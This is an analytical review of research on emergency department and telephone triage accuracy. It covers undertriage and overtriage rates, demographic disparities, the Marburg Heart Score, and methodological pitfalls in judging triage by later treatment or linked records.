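The death rate falls with each less urgent triage level, as it should. Yet 32 of the 105 patients who died, or 30%, were initially assigned level 3 or lower, as were 117 of the 409 who went to intensive care. Not all of these were triage errors, since some patients die of causes that no nurse could have foreseen or would have died even with faster care.

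The seven-site study was also too small to show who gets undertriaged. With 2% of level 3 patients dying, a comparison by race or age would have relied on only a few deaths. Admission has a further weakness as a check on triage. Hinson and colleagues cite evidence that a patient's triage level affects how many tests doctors order and whether they admit the patient. If doctors admit some patients partly because a nurse chose level 2, the scale will look more accurate than it is.

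### Counting errors in five million visits

Sax and colleagues set out to classify every visit as correctly triaged, undertriaged or overtriaged. They used 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020, when all of them used version 4 of the ESI. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses drew up a list of treatments and events that the electronic record captures, and ranked them by how critical they are. They combined this list with a count of the kinds of resource each patient used, which gave a rule for every level:

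| Nurse's level | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | Fewer than two kinds of resource and no critical treatment |
| 2 | A lifesaving treatment within an hour of arrival | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 3 | Any critical treatment during the visit | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | More than one kind of resource, any listed treatment, or admission | No resources |
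| 5 | Any resource, any listed treatment, or admission | (not possible) |

Lifesaving treatment includes a breathing tube, a blood transfusion, and transfer to intensive care or an operating room. Death in the department also counts. Critical treatment includes all of these at any time in the visit, plus a second group of drugs, injected psychiatric medication, and breathing support through a mask.

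The team refined the rules on more than 400 records until the computer's classifications matched the reviewers' over 90% of the time. Pairs of clinicians then read 200 randomly chosen records without seeing the computer's classifications, and their judgments matched the computer's in 96% of cases. The disagreements mostly involved pain, long consultations and psychosocial problems, which are poorly recorded in the electronic data.

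The eight reviewers had also written the rules, so this check mainly shows that the computer applied the rules as they intended. A random sample of 200 visits would also contain only about seven cases of undertriage, too few to show whether the rules detect it well.

By these rules, nurses overtriaged 28.9% of visits and undertriaged 3.3%, for a total mistriage rate of 32.2%. Sax and colleagues consider the undertriage clinically meaningful in about a third of the 176,131 undertriaged visits. Most of these 57,794 visits were by patients at level 3 or 4 who went on to need critical treatment. Examples include a patient with a stroke at level 4 who needed a clot-dissolving drug, and a patient in septic shock at level 3 who needed a breathing tube.

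Nurses had assigned level 3 or lower to about a third of the patients who received critical treatment, so the scale's sensitivity was low, at 65.9%. Among patients who needed a lifesaving treatment within the first hour, 60.9% were undertriaged under the rules, but most of these were at level 2 and would usually have got a room quickly. The 14.1% at levels 3 to 5, about 4,000 people over five years, are more worrying.

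Under these rules, triage decisions are classified using later events that nurses could not have known about at the time. This is especially a problem for measuring overtriage. A nurse who gives a newly confused patient level 2 is following the handbook, but if the confusion clears and the patient needs only a blood test, the visit counts as an error. Some of the 28.9% of visits classed as overtriage must therefore reflect sensible caution.

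One drug, concentrated dextrose, also accounts for about a fifth of all the clinically meaningful undertriage in the study. Dextrose is a sugar solution for dangerously low blood sugar, and it was the drug given in 11,984 (49.5%) of the 24,181 level 3 visits in which patients later received one of the second group of critical drugs. Just over half of the patients given dextrose were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, diabetes drugs that can cause low blood sugar. Some may have arrived with normal blood sugar and become ill after hours without food. Sax and colleagues hint at this when they suggest that level 2 might have brought earlier meals and glucose checks. A model trained to predict this kind of undertriage would partly be trained to recognise people with diabetes, which could be useful but would not help a nurse spot a heart attack that feels like indigestion.

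### Which patients nurses undertriaged

The team then estimated how the risk of each error varied with each patient characteristic, holding constant the other characteristics, the hospital, and the vital signs at triage. In this table, a value of 1.18 means an 18% higher risk than in the comparison group.

| Patients compared | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|
| Black with White | 1.18 | 1.05 |
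| Hispanic with White | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Women with men | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Aged 80 or over with aged 18 to 29 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Main language not English with English | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Taking insulin or a sulfonylurea with not | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Many chronic illnesses with few | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| Arrived by ambulance with not | 1.09 | 0.68 |

Black men had a 41% higher risk of undertriage than White women. With five million visits, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its significance. The excess risk for Black patients is large enough to take seriously. The paper's discussion also lists Hispanic patients among those with higher rates of mistriage, but that difference appears only in the raw percentages and disappears after adjustment.

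Statistical adjustment can explain a disparity, but it can also hide one. Among visits that the rules did not count as overtriage, nurses undertriaged 6.1% of visits by Black patients and 4.2% of visits by White patients, a ratio of 1.45 before adjustment and 1.18 after. Undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals. If Black patients more often go to hospitals that make more errors, adjusting for the hospital removes a difference that those patients experience. The adjusted ratio is better for judging whether a nurse treats two similar patients differently, while the unadjusted ratio is better for judging which patients are undertriaged more often.

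### Why findings on age and sex conflict

The low risk for older patients in California contradicts most earlier work. Hinson and colleagues studied 96,071 adult visits to one hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where the treating doctor recorded a second ESI level at the end of each visit, knowing how it had turned out. They counted a visit as undertriaged when the nurse's level fell in a less urgent band than the doctor's. Compared with patients aged 18 to 29, those aged 70 or over had 1.5 times the odds of undertriage at level 3 and 2.2 times the odds at levels 4 and 5. *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients* adds that emergency patients with vague complaints are older than average and at higher risk of a bad outcome.

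A study from Peshawar, Pakistan, *Accuracy of Emergency Room Triage Using Emergency Severity Index (ESI)* (Rashid, Ullah and colleagues, 2021), adds little independent evidence for the Brazilian result unless there is an explanation for how closely the two studies' figures match. It reports odds of 1.49 and 2.18 for patients aged 65 and over, in line with the Brazilian study, and many of its other figures are also almost identical. For a heart rate of 130 or more, both studies give odds of 2.17 with a confidence interval of 1.61 to 2.88. The Pakistani sample was a tenth of the size, so its intervals should be about three times as wide.

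The Brazilian and Californian results can both be right, because they answer different questions. Suppose a department sees 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients, and that serious illness is four times as common among the older ones:

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly urgent | 200 | 50 |
| Truly urgent but given a low level | 40 | 15 |
| Not urgent and given a low level | 640 | 760 |
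| Undertriage per visit | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Truly urgent, among patients given a low level | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| Miss rate among the truly urgent | 20% | 30% |

Nurses are better at recognising urgent illness in the older patients, missing 20% of it compared with 30% in younger patients. Older patients still have more undertriage per visit, and those given a low level are about three times as likely to be urgently ill as younger patients given a low level, but only because more older patients are seriously ill. Hinson and colleagues looked at patients who had received a given level, so their result is a good reason to check on older people in the waiting room, but it doesn't show that nurses are worse at recognising urgency in them.

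Sax and colleagues compared undertriage with correct triage and left overtriaged patients out of the comparison. This can reverse a result when one group has much more overtriage than another. The same thing happens in Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, which covers 74,564 visits for mental and behavioural health at 15 US emergency departments. The raw counts in the two papers give these percentages:

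| | Adults 18–29 | Adults 60–69 | Children 5–9 | Children 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtriage, of all visits | 41% | 23% | 81% | 53% |
| Undertriage, of all visits | 3.3% | 3.7% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Undertriage, leaving out overtriaged visits | 5.6% | 4.7% | 34% | 18% |

Nurses undertriaged people in their sixties slightly more often per visit than young adults, but young adults have the higher rate when overtriaged visits are excluded. The last row gives a ratio of 0.85 for people in their sixties relative to young adults, and full adjustment barely changes it, to 0.83. The youngest children had a lower rate per visit, but nearly double the adjusted odds (1.97) when overtriaged visits are excluded. None of these figures is the share of truly urgent patients who were undertriaged, which would show whether nurses overlook serious illness more often at some ages.

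The results on sex are more consistent, with one exception. In Brazil, women had 0.81 times the odds men had of undertriage to level 3, with no difference between the sexes at levels 4 and 5. In the children's study, boys had higher odds than girls. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues, 2023) reports a small difference in the other direction at a Boston hospital, where nurses sent patients to low-, middle- or high-acuity areas using the hospital's own guidelines rather than the ESI. Among patients who were in the high-acuity area at the end of their visit, men had slightly lower odds than women (odds ratio 0.91) of having started in a lower-acuity area.

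The Boston figure is the nearest of these to a miss rate, because it starts from patients who ended up in intensive emergency care. But it counts patients whom nurses wrongly send to the high-acuity area as urgent and correctly triaged if they stay there. Nurses initially sent men there more readily, and if some of those men didn't need it, the miss rate for men would look lower than it is. The Californian figure could be wrong in the other direction, because if doctors treat heart attacks less aggressively in women, fewer women will receive the treatments that reveal undertriage. Neither study can show how much of its result comes from such effects, so whether nurses miss urgent illness more often in men or in women remains open.

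### Race, language and symptoms nobody can measure

The evidence on race is more consistent. In a study of 297,355 visits in Boston, Black patients had 0.76 times and Hispanic patients 0.87 times the odds of going straight to the high-acuity area, after adjustment for age, sex, ambulance arrival and whether the visit ended in admission, discharge or death. Among patients who ended up in the high-acuity area, Black patients had 1.47 times and Hispanic patients 1.27 times the odds of having started in a lower-acuity area, which suggests undertriage rather than milder illness.

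Peitzman and colleagues expected the gap to depend on how much a nurse must rely on the patient's own account, so they grouped complaints on that basis. Among patients with chest pain, Black patients had 1.68 times the odds of White patients of being first triaged too low. Among patients with shortness of breath, Hispanic patients had 1.54 times the odds of White patients. The researchers found no significant gap for fever, low blood pressure or confusion. Every patient with a stroke alert or the kind of heart attack that shows clearly on an electrocardiogram went to the high-acuity area, because a protocol required it.

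The result for protocols is persuasive because a fixed rule leaves little room for a nurse's impression. The contrast between symptoms and measurements is less certain because far fewer patients came with fever or confusion. The estimate for Black patients with confusion is 1.28, with a range from 0.64 to 2.55, which is compatible with no gap or with a gap larger than the one for chest pain.

In the children's study, nurses undertriaged 10.4% of visits by children whose families preferred Spanish, compared with 8.3% for English. Adjustment widened the difference, making the odds of undertriage 1.31 times as high for the Spanish group. In California, adults whose main language was not English had a slightly lower risk of undertriage than English speakers. The results may differ because a nurse assessing a behavioural complaint has little to go on except conversation, and Hoffmann and colleagues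 note that emergency staff often fail to use professional interpreters. The Californian figure also combines all languages other than English.

Nurses undertriaged similar shares of visits by Hispanic (8.1%), Black (8.3%) and White (8.5%) children. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 1.46 times as high for Hispanic children and 1.28 times as high for Black children as for White children. This gap comes entirely from the adjustment, because the raw odds are still almost equal when overtriaged visits are excluded. This could happen if Hispanic and Black children went more often to hospitals with fewer errors overall, but were undertriaged more often than White children within each hospital.

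The registry used in the children's study also does not record whether children are a danger to themselves or others, which the handbook treats as grounds for level 2. The researchers had to rely on vital signs, pain, alertness, drugs and resources instead. If a nurse places a suicidal child with normal vital signs at level 3, the study can therefore count that as correct triage. For the same reason, the 57% overtriage rate probably includes many children whom nurses were right to put at level 2.

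### When treatment is the yardstick

Most of these studies infer what patients needed from what they received. For example, two people with the same broken wrist might both be assigned level 4. If one gets an X-ray and intravenous morphine, those are two kinds of resource, so by the rules of Sax and colleagues the nurse undertriaged that patient. Tablets don't count as a resource, so if the other patient gets an X-ray and a tablet, that patient counts as correctly triaged even if the tablet does nothing for the pain.

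Judging patients' needs by the treatment they received could easily distort comparisons between groups. *Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Severity Index Scores* cites several studies in which Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than White patients to receive opioids for similar conditions, including broken bones. Where that is true, a study that relies on treatment will miss some undertriage of Black and Hispanic patients.

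The size of the distortion depends on whether undertreatment follows the triage level. Let m be the true miss rate in a group. Let h be the chance that a truly urgent patient with a high level gets the treatment that researchers look for, and l the same chance for one with a low level. If only truly urgent patients receive that treatment, the measured miss rate is

m × l / (m × l + (1 − m) × h).

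If urgent patients are equally likely to get the right treatment whether nurses gave them a low level or a high one, l and h cancel, and the study finds the true miss rate however much undertreatment there is. In a hypothetical case where l and h differ, nurses miss 30% of urgent patients in group A and 40% in group B. Urgent patients have a 90% chance of the right treatment, except those in group B with a low level, who have a 60% chance. The measured miss rates are then 30% and 31%, so the study finds a gap of one percentage point instead of ten. The gap shrinks because the study leaves out more of the group B patients whom the nurse rated too low and the doctor then undertreated.

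Judging triage by later treatment can also exaggerate undertriage. Sax and colleagues count an injection of psychiatric medication as critical treatment, and Hoffmann and colleagues include drugs that staff use to restrain a patient. If staff sedate Black patients more readily than White patients who behave in the same way, the records will show more undertriage of Black patients, even though the bias was in the treatment.

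Doctors do not always do less for Black and Hispanic patients. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) examined 249,829 visits for five common complaints to seven emergency departments in the northeastern United States. Black patients with chest pain received less urgent triage levels than White patients, averaging 2.62 against 2.55, but doctors did more work during their visits, averaging 4.32 units against 3.55 on a billing scale that rises with tests and procedures. The difference in work persisted among patients at level 3, at 3.90 units against 3.04.

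Joseph and colleagues see a fault in triage because nurses gave less urgent ratings to patients who went on to need more care. That is plausible, but White patients in the study were also more likely to have a primary care doctor in the same network. A doctor may order more tests for someone with no records and no follow-up appointment, however urgent the illness is. The comparison also accounted for few differences between the groups other than age.

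Following patients after they leave would avoid some of these problems, because a death at home or a heart attack diagnosed a week later doesn't depend on what the first doctor chose to do. Sax and colleagues did not look at such outcomes. Both they and Hoffmann and colleagues also left out patients who went home before a clinician saw them. Patients rated less urgent usually wait longest and have the most time to give up, so both studies probably missed some patients harmed by undertriage.

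## Telephone triage checked against later diagnoses

Telephone triage services usually don't learn what their callers are later diagnosed with. To identify undertriaged callers, researchers have to get the diagnosis from the caller's doctor or a hospital and link it to the call record. Much of this research is Dutch, partly because everyone in the Netherlands is registered with a general practitioner (GP), whose files include letters from the hospital.

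### What nurses add to the script

A Dutch team studied 2,023 calls about chest pain, pressure or tightness to nine out-of-hours services between 2014 and 2016. In 227 calls the patient had acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina), and in 58 another life-threatening illness, such as a blood clot in the lungs. The triage script gave a high urgency (care within an hour) to 73% of these 285 patients (its sensitivity) and a low urgency to 43% of everyone else (its specificity). Nurses overruled it in 13.2% of the calls, mostly to raise the urgency. Their changes raised sensitivity to 86% and lowered specificity to 34%.

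Nurses would have caught some of these extra patients just by raising the urgency of more callers at random. Their changes raised the number of callers rated high urgency by about 178, and about 35 of those had a life-threatening illness. Picking 178 callers at random from those the script rated low would have caught about 17. So roughly half of the gain came from rating more callers as urgent, and the other half from something the nurses knew that the script didn't use.

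The script's seven questions about chest pain cover its type, duration, severity, course, location and spread, and any accompanying symptoms. They leave out the patient's age, sex and history of heart disease. Patients given a high urgency were 63 years old on average, compared with 53 for the others, and were more likely to recognise their symptoms from an earlier heart problem (31% against 22%). Nurses could also consult the supervising doctor. The study doesn't report why nurses overruled the script, so it can't show which of these factors mattered most. A developer who trained a model only on the answers to the script's questions would leave out all of them.

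I would not put too much weight on the exact size of the gain. In about 15% of the calls, the records left the final urgency unclear, so three GPs decided it without knowing the diagnosis. Some of the improvement may reflect the GPs' judgement rather than the nurse's.

Even after overruling, the urgency level was a weak indicator of life-threatening illness. The probability of such an illness was 14% overall, 18% for patients with a high urgency and 6% for those with a low one. Of the 41 seriously ill patients whose final urgency was still low, 36 were due to be seen within three hours, and only two were given telephone advice alone.

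### Why breathlessness is harder

Nurses overruled the script more than twice as often when callers were short of breath as when they had chest discomfort, but they caught no more of the dangerous illness. *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* covers 1,833 adults who called two Dutch services between September 2020 and August 2021, and compares its results with those from a study of chest discomfort. The last three rows of this table are calculated from the two studies' counts and percentages.

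| | Chest discomfort | Shortness of breath |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a life-threatening illness | 285 of 2,023 | 305 of 1,833 |
| Calls in which staff overruled the script | 13% | 30% |
| Sensitivity before and after overruling | 73%, 86% | 56%, 54% |
| Specificity before and after overruling | 43%, 34% | 61%, 65% |
| Net change in patients with a high urgency | 178 more | 68 fewer |
| Of these, seriously ill | 35 | 5 |
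| Seriously ill if staff had picked at random | 17 | 15 |

The last two rows suggest that nurses also knew something useful about the breathless callers. They took 68 patients off the high-urgency list, and only 5 of them were seriously ill, compared with about 15 if the 68 had been chosen at random. The nurses used this knowledge mainly to avoid false alarms, while nurses handling chest discomfort used theirs to avoid missing serious illness.

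The researchers suggest that nurses are more cautious about chest pain because missed heart attacks cause most of the disasters at these services. That may be part of the reason, but the habits of a particular service probably matter too. In *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes* (Manten, Hummel and colleagues, 2025), a study of chest pain calls in the Dutch city of Alkmaar, staff lowered the script's urgency level more often than they raised it.

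Among breathless callers, the script gave a low urgency to 13 of the 14 patients with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and to 10 of the 16 with a blood clot in the lungs. Researchers listening to the recordings identified 222 patients who could not speak in full sentences, and the script gave 75 of them a low urgency. The study excluded patients whom the nurse had found unstable at the start of the call, so these figures leave out the most obvious emergencies.

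Severe COVID-19 accounted for 110 of the 305 life-threatening illnesses, but it doesn't explain the script's poor sensitivity, which would have been 58% instead of 56% without those patients. Spek, Dobbe and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage*, also looked at calls from the spring of 2019, before the pandemic. Sensitivity was lower for breathlessness than for chest discomfort in both periods, at 64% and 77% before the pandemic and 60% and 85% during the first wave. However, the researchers could get a diagnosis for only 36% of callers, mainly because many GPs did not want to take part.

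Undertriage of breathless callers matters because many of them are very ill. *More emergency patients presenting with chest pain* cites a study of emergency callers in northern Denmark. Callers whose complaint was recorded as "breathing difficulty" or "unclear problem" were four to six times as likely to die within 30 days as those with chest pain.

### Women, men and heart attacks without chest pain

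Among callers with chest pain, the Dutch studies find no sign that telephone triage misses more heart attacks in women than in men. Many people expect such a difference because hospital studies have often found that women with heart disease have less typical symptoms and longer delays. In the study of 2,023 calls, the final urgency was high for 89% of the women and 88% of the men with ACS. The script's own rating was high for 75% of the women and 76% of the men. *Call Characteristics of Patients Suspected of Transient Ischemic Attack (TIA) or Stroke* likewise reports that Dutch services often gave a high urgency to both women and men.

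In Alkmaar, Manten and colleagues found that staff assigned the top urgency level, an immediate ambulance, to 33 of the 46 women with ACS (72%) and 34 of the 53 men with ACS (64%). Women who called about chest pain were less likely than men to have ACS (5.4% against 8.5%), yet about as many of them got an ambulance. The researchers conclude that triage may be overcautious for women.

With so few patients, the difference between 72% and 64% could easily be due to chance, or to missed diagnoses. The study had follow-up for about 850 women, and not all of them had hospital tests. If five of the women given a lower urgency had an undiagnosed heart attack, the figure for women would fall to 65%, almost the same as for men. More missed cases would put women behind men. I think the study suggests that women who report chest pain by telephone are not obviously worse off than men, but it doesn't show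 that they do better.

These studies also include only people who called about chest discomfort. In *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration*, Møller, Rytgaard and colleagues (2022) instead selected calls by diagnosis. They studied 5,418 calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and its medical helpline about patients whom a hospital diagnosed with a heart attack within 24 hours. Call-takers had recorded a main complaint other than chest pain in 24% of the calls. They sent an emergency ambulance to 90% of the patients with chest pain but only 40% of those without it. The patients without chest pain were older (median age 73.5 against 67.5), and more of them were women (44% against 31%).

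Even call-takers who treat the sexes alike can send ambulances to a smaller share of women with heart attacks than men. Call-takers recorded no chest pain for 31% of the women with heart attacks and 21% of the men. If they decided only by the complaint, sending ambulances to 90% of patients with recorded chest pain and 40% of those without, 74% of the women and 80% of the men would get one. A paired-edit test that changed only the caller's sex would not reveal this gap in a model that behaved the same way.

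Some of the difference between 90% and 40% may come from which phone number people called. Of the calls about patients without chest pain, 46% went to the helpline instead of the emergency number, compared with 32% of the calls about patients with chest pain. The call-taker also chose which complaint to record, so a patient who mentioned chest pain late in the call may be counted as not having it. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* (Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod, 2017) connects undertriage in Copenhagen with unusual descriptions of symptoms.

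It is less clear how much harm came from not sending emergency ambulances. Within 30 days, 11% of the patients without chest pain died, compared with 3% of those with it. But when Møller and colleagues estimated the effect of sending an emergency ambulance to every patient without chest pain, they found no improvement in survival. They suspect that the sickest patients were already the most likely to get one, and they had no measure of how ill each patient was during the call. Distances to hospital in Denmark are also short. The study is therefore good evidence that call-takers underrate these heart attacks, but it can't show how many deaths result.

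### Why older callers look worse in Tokyo than in England

In *Factors associated with undertriage*, Inokuchi, Jin and colleagues (2021) studied callers to a private service in Tokyo that sends doctors to people's homes. Nurses had told 19,759 callers that they needed care within one hour or six hours, and a doctor then visited each of them. The doctors decided that 263 needed an ambulance. The researchers counted these patients as undertriaged and compared them with 10,479 who needed a hospital or clinic but no ambulance. The undertriaged patients had a median age of 46, against 21 for the others. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 15 times as high for patients aged 75 or over as for children under 15. Diabetes, dementia and a past stroke each roughly doubled the odds.

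In this comparison, about one in six patients aged 75 or over needed an ambulance, compared with about one in a hundred children. Nurses therefore have good reason to worry about older callers given a middling urgency. But the one-in-six figure isn't a miss rate, because the study leaves out patients for whom the nurse called an ambulance straight away. If nurses sent ambulances to most of the seriously ill older callers, the true miss rate could be low. Some frail patients may also have needed an ambulance only because they couldn't travel any other way. Inokuchi and colleagues could not check this because they had no information on what happened at the hospital.

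An English study, *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025), found no such pattern. The researchers linked 98,946 calls handled by NHS 111, England's urgent care line, with hospital records for the next 24 hours. In each case, a call handler without clinical training first worked through a script, and then a clinician, usually a nurse, called the patient back and reassessed the urgency using different software. Among patients admitted to hospital, those aged 75 to 84 had 0.72 times the odds of being undertriaged by the clinician compared with those aged 45 to 54. Callers with breathlessness had 0.58 times the odds of those with abdominal pain.

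The two results on age are compatible. The English comparison starts from patients who needed a hospital bed, while the Tokyo one starts from patients assigned the same urgency. Older people can do worse in the Tokyo comparison just because more of them are seriously ill. Both results appear in the Dutch breathlessness study, where the script's sensitivity was similar at all ages but a low urgency rating was less reassuring for older callers.

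The English finding on breathlessness is harder to reconcile with the Dutch one. The comparison group may matter, because abdominal pain could be even harder to triage than breathlessness. English clinicians also assessed only the calls that NHS 111 passed on to them, after it had sent the most obvious emergencies directly to an ambulance or emergency department.

In England, undertriage depended much more on which clinician and service handled the call than on the patient. Clinicians had given a low urgency (care less urgent than within six hours) to 18.6% of the patients whom hospitals later admitted. The odds of this were 5.6 times as high at one service as at another, although both used the same software and a similar mix of staff. Among the middle 95% of clinicians, the highest odds were about 16 times the lowest. The odds were also higher for very short calls and for calls between midnight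 and 6 am. The urgency levels used to train a model could therefore contain far more undertriage if they came from one service rather than another, even if the patients' symptoms were similar.

In the same data, the call handlers thought that 71% of callers needed care within two hours, and this group included 82% of the patients whom hospitals later admitted. A random 71% of callers would have included about 71% of those patients. The clinicians, who spoke to the callers second, chose only 20% of them but caught 45% of the later admissions, compared with about 20% by chance. They were better at distinguishing patients who would be admitted from those who would not, but they missed more admissions because they rated far fewer callers as urgent. The comparison is a little unfair to the handlers, because they had already dealt with many of the clearest cases, which are not in the data.

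### The Marburg Heart Score on old records and live calls

If the Dutch script leaves out age and medical history, adding them ought to help. GPs already had a simple way to do so. The Marburg Heart Score, which researchers developed in 2010 to rule out heart disease in daytime surgeries, gives one point for each of the following:

- being a woman aged 65 or over or a man aged 55 or over
- known disease of the heart or blood vessels
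- pain that gets worse with exercise
- pain that pressing on the chest does not reproduce
- the patient's own belief that the heart is the cause

Manten, De Clercq and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score*, tested the score on the Alkmaar service's records from 2017. They calculated what each caller would have scored and looked for major events (death or urgent illness needing hospital treatment) within six weeks. A cut-off of two points would have missed 42 major events, compared with 40 for the script, and led to 199 fewer referrals. The score also ranked patients better, with a C-statistic of 0.74 compared with 0.66 for the script, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

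The advantage was less impressive for heart attacks. For acute coronary syndrome (ACS) alone, the score missed 21 cases and the script missed 14. Still, the results were promising enough for a prospective test, which Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026) ran at the same service from December 2022 to May 2023 and reported in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*. Staff asked the questions during real calls, but the answers didn't affect anyone's care.

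| | Records from 2017 | Live calls, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 1,433 | 280 |
| Major events | 235 | 36 |
| C-statistic, score and script | 0.74, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.62 |
| Sensitivity, score and script | 82%, 83% | 89%, 97% |
| Specificity, score and script | 59%, 42% | 28%, 20% |
| Patients with two or more points | 48% | 74% |

On live calls, the score missed four of the 36 major events and the script missed one. The score's C-statistic was still slightly higher, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. The researchers concluded that the score was no better than the script and that its extra misses made it unsuitable for telephone triage.

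The last row of the table suggests one reason for the change. In 2017, staff did not routinely ask callers whether exercise made the pain worse or whether they thought it was their heart. When the researchers could not find an answer in the record, they counted the symptom as absent. The score on old records must therefore have depended heavily on age and medical history, which are usually on file. Once staff asked the questions, many more people reached two points, and the same cut-off separated patients differently.

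Gaps in old records can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose a nurse asks about pain on climbing stairs only when something else in the call suggests a heart attack. A note about stairs then marks the patients who had already worried the nurse, and a score or model that uses the note benefits from the nurse's suspicion. If software later asks every caller about stairs, many people with harmless pain will say yes, and the answer will be much less informative. Testing a language model on old call notes has the same problem. The notes contain only what the nurse chose to record, perhaps after deciding how urgent the call was, while in a live service the model would have to work from what callers say.

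The live test also had flaws. Staff completed the extra questions for only 22% of eligible callers, and did so more often when the caller seemed ill. Of the patients in the analysis, 81% had a high urgency, compared with 62% of those left out. This favours the script, because if staff mostly ask the extra questions of people it already rates as urgent, the patients it misses rarely enter the study. Its sensitivity of 97% is therefore probably too high. The study also recorded only 36 major events, although the researchers had calculated that they needed at least 70. The live test therefore doesn't prove that the score is worse than the script, but it does show that the score's advantage on old records was not reliable enough to act on.

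In October 2024 the developers of the Dutch script revised its chest pain questions using a prediction rule called Safety First, which had a C-statistic of 0.77 to 0.79 for ACS in its original study. They converted the rule into a decision tree, which went into use before anyone had tested it on other patients. When Manten and colleagues applied the revised version to their 280 callers, it gave only a third of them a high urgency and missed 22 of the 36 major events, including 6 of the 13 cases of ACS. These results probably make the revised version look worse than it is, because staff had not asked some of the new questions and the researchers again counted missing answers as "no". But they are worrying enough that someone should check the version now in use against real outcomes soon.

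### Patients whom linked records miss

In the chest discomfort study, a further 972 callers had no diagnosis available. They were similar to those with a diagnosis in age, symptoms and how the call went, which is reassuring, but they may still have been more or less likely to have had a heart attack.

The diagnosis on file can also be wrong. After the nurses' changes, about 600 callers were rated low urgency and had no life-threatening illness on record, and many of them never went to a hospital. If 2% of these 600 had an ACS that nobody recognised, 12 more misses would raise the miss rate from 14% to 18%. Researchers try to catch such cases by waiting, for 30 days in the breathlessness study and six weeks in Alkmaar. That helps when a patient gets worse and seeks care again, but not when the patient recovers at home.

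Some undertriage is discovered only because patients ignore the advice. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million NHS 111 calls in Yorkshire and the Humber to emergency department records. Of the patients advised to look after themselves or see a primary care service, 11% went to an emergency department. If some groups are more likely than others to follow the advice and stay at home, undertriage will look rarer among them.

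Studies of triage accuracy can't count callers who hang up before anyone answers, however ill they were, because those callers have no urgency level to check. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* reports that nearly 3.7 million callers to NHS 111 in 2022, or 18%, ended the call before speaking to an adviser.

Linked records can also show undertriage where there was none. A child with a fever may be well enough to stay at home at noon and have sepsis by midnight. That call would count as undertriage in the English study, even if the clinician had told the parents which signs to watch for and they took the child to hospital as soon as those signs appeared. Sexton and colleagues therefore speak of "potential" undertriage. They add that 63% of the patients in their admission group left hospital within a day, and that some of those had come in for planned treatment.

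This matters less for chest pain than for infections. In the live test of the Marburg score, doctors diagnosed about 80% of the major events on the day of the call, so most of those patients were probably already ill when they called. For the rest, the linked record doesn't show whether the nurse overlooked a warning sign or the patient had none to report yet, so someone has to listen to the recorded call to find out.

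## Recorded calls judged by experts and test calls by actors

Listening to a recorded call can show that the written record is wrong. When Erkelens and colleagues listened to the recordings of the Dutch stroke calls, they found the final urgency unclear in about a fifth of them, because nurses had overruled the script without entering the new level. In one call, the nurse tells the caller that an ambulance will come immediately, while the system still shows U3, which means care within three hours. A researcher working from the database would count that call as undertriage if the patient had a stroke, and a model trained on the database would learn that such a patient can wait.

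### Undertriaged calls in Copenhagen

Gamst-Jensen and colleagues looked for undertriage at Copenhagen's medical helpline by joining its call records to ambulance and hospital records. They counted a call as potentially undertriaged if it met three criteria:

1. The helpline offered no home visit, emergency department appointment or hospital admission.
2. The caller rang the emergency number for an ambulance within two hours.
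3. The patient went to hospital by ambulance and stayed as an inpatient.

After the team removed psychiatric complaints, children's fever seizures and calls unrelated to the original complaint, 327 calls remained. The researchers put the undertriage rate at 0.04%, which is 327 divided by all 937,056 calls to the helpline in 2014. This figure is a share of all calls, not a miss rate. It may also be too low, because the abstract gives the study period as six and a half weeks. If all 327 calls came from those weeks, the share would be about eight times as high.

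The criteria leave out patients who waited more than two hours, who reached hospital through their own GP, or who died at home. They also include some patients who were probably not undertriaged, such as a man who had inhaled smoke and stayed in hospital for social reasons.

The team transcribed 31 of the calls, about 19 patients, and scored them on a Dutch scale of communication skills. Communication was acceptable in 21 of them, so bad communication can't be the whole explanation. In one call, an elderly woman who was audibly short of breath reported severe abdominal pain and compared it to her past kidney stones. The call-handler suggested two paracetamol and bed, because it was "probably just a stomach infection". She later rang for an ambulance, and this time the service treated the problem as chest pain. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues call this a fixation error, because the handler settled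 on a stomach infection and stopped considering anything else. Another patient, a 75-year-old woman with abdominal pain, was having a heart attack. Her husband rang three times, and the third call scored 95% for communication.

Some callers played down their symptoms, which made the handler's job harder. A man with severe abdominal pain suggested he might just be constipated or have eaten too much, but he had a gallstone. Scripted questions may also make the job harder. Conversation analysis in the thesis *Safe telephone triage of acute cardiovascular symptoms* (2020) found that either/or questions, such as whether a pain is oppressive, stabbing or stinging, can cause trouble between nurse and caller. A caller whose pain is none of these has to choose the nearest word or explain.

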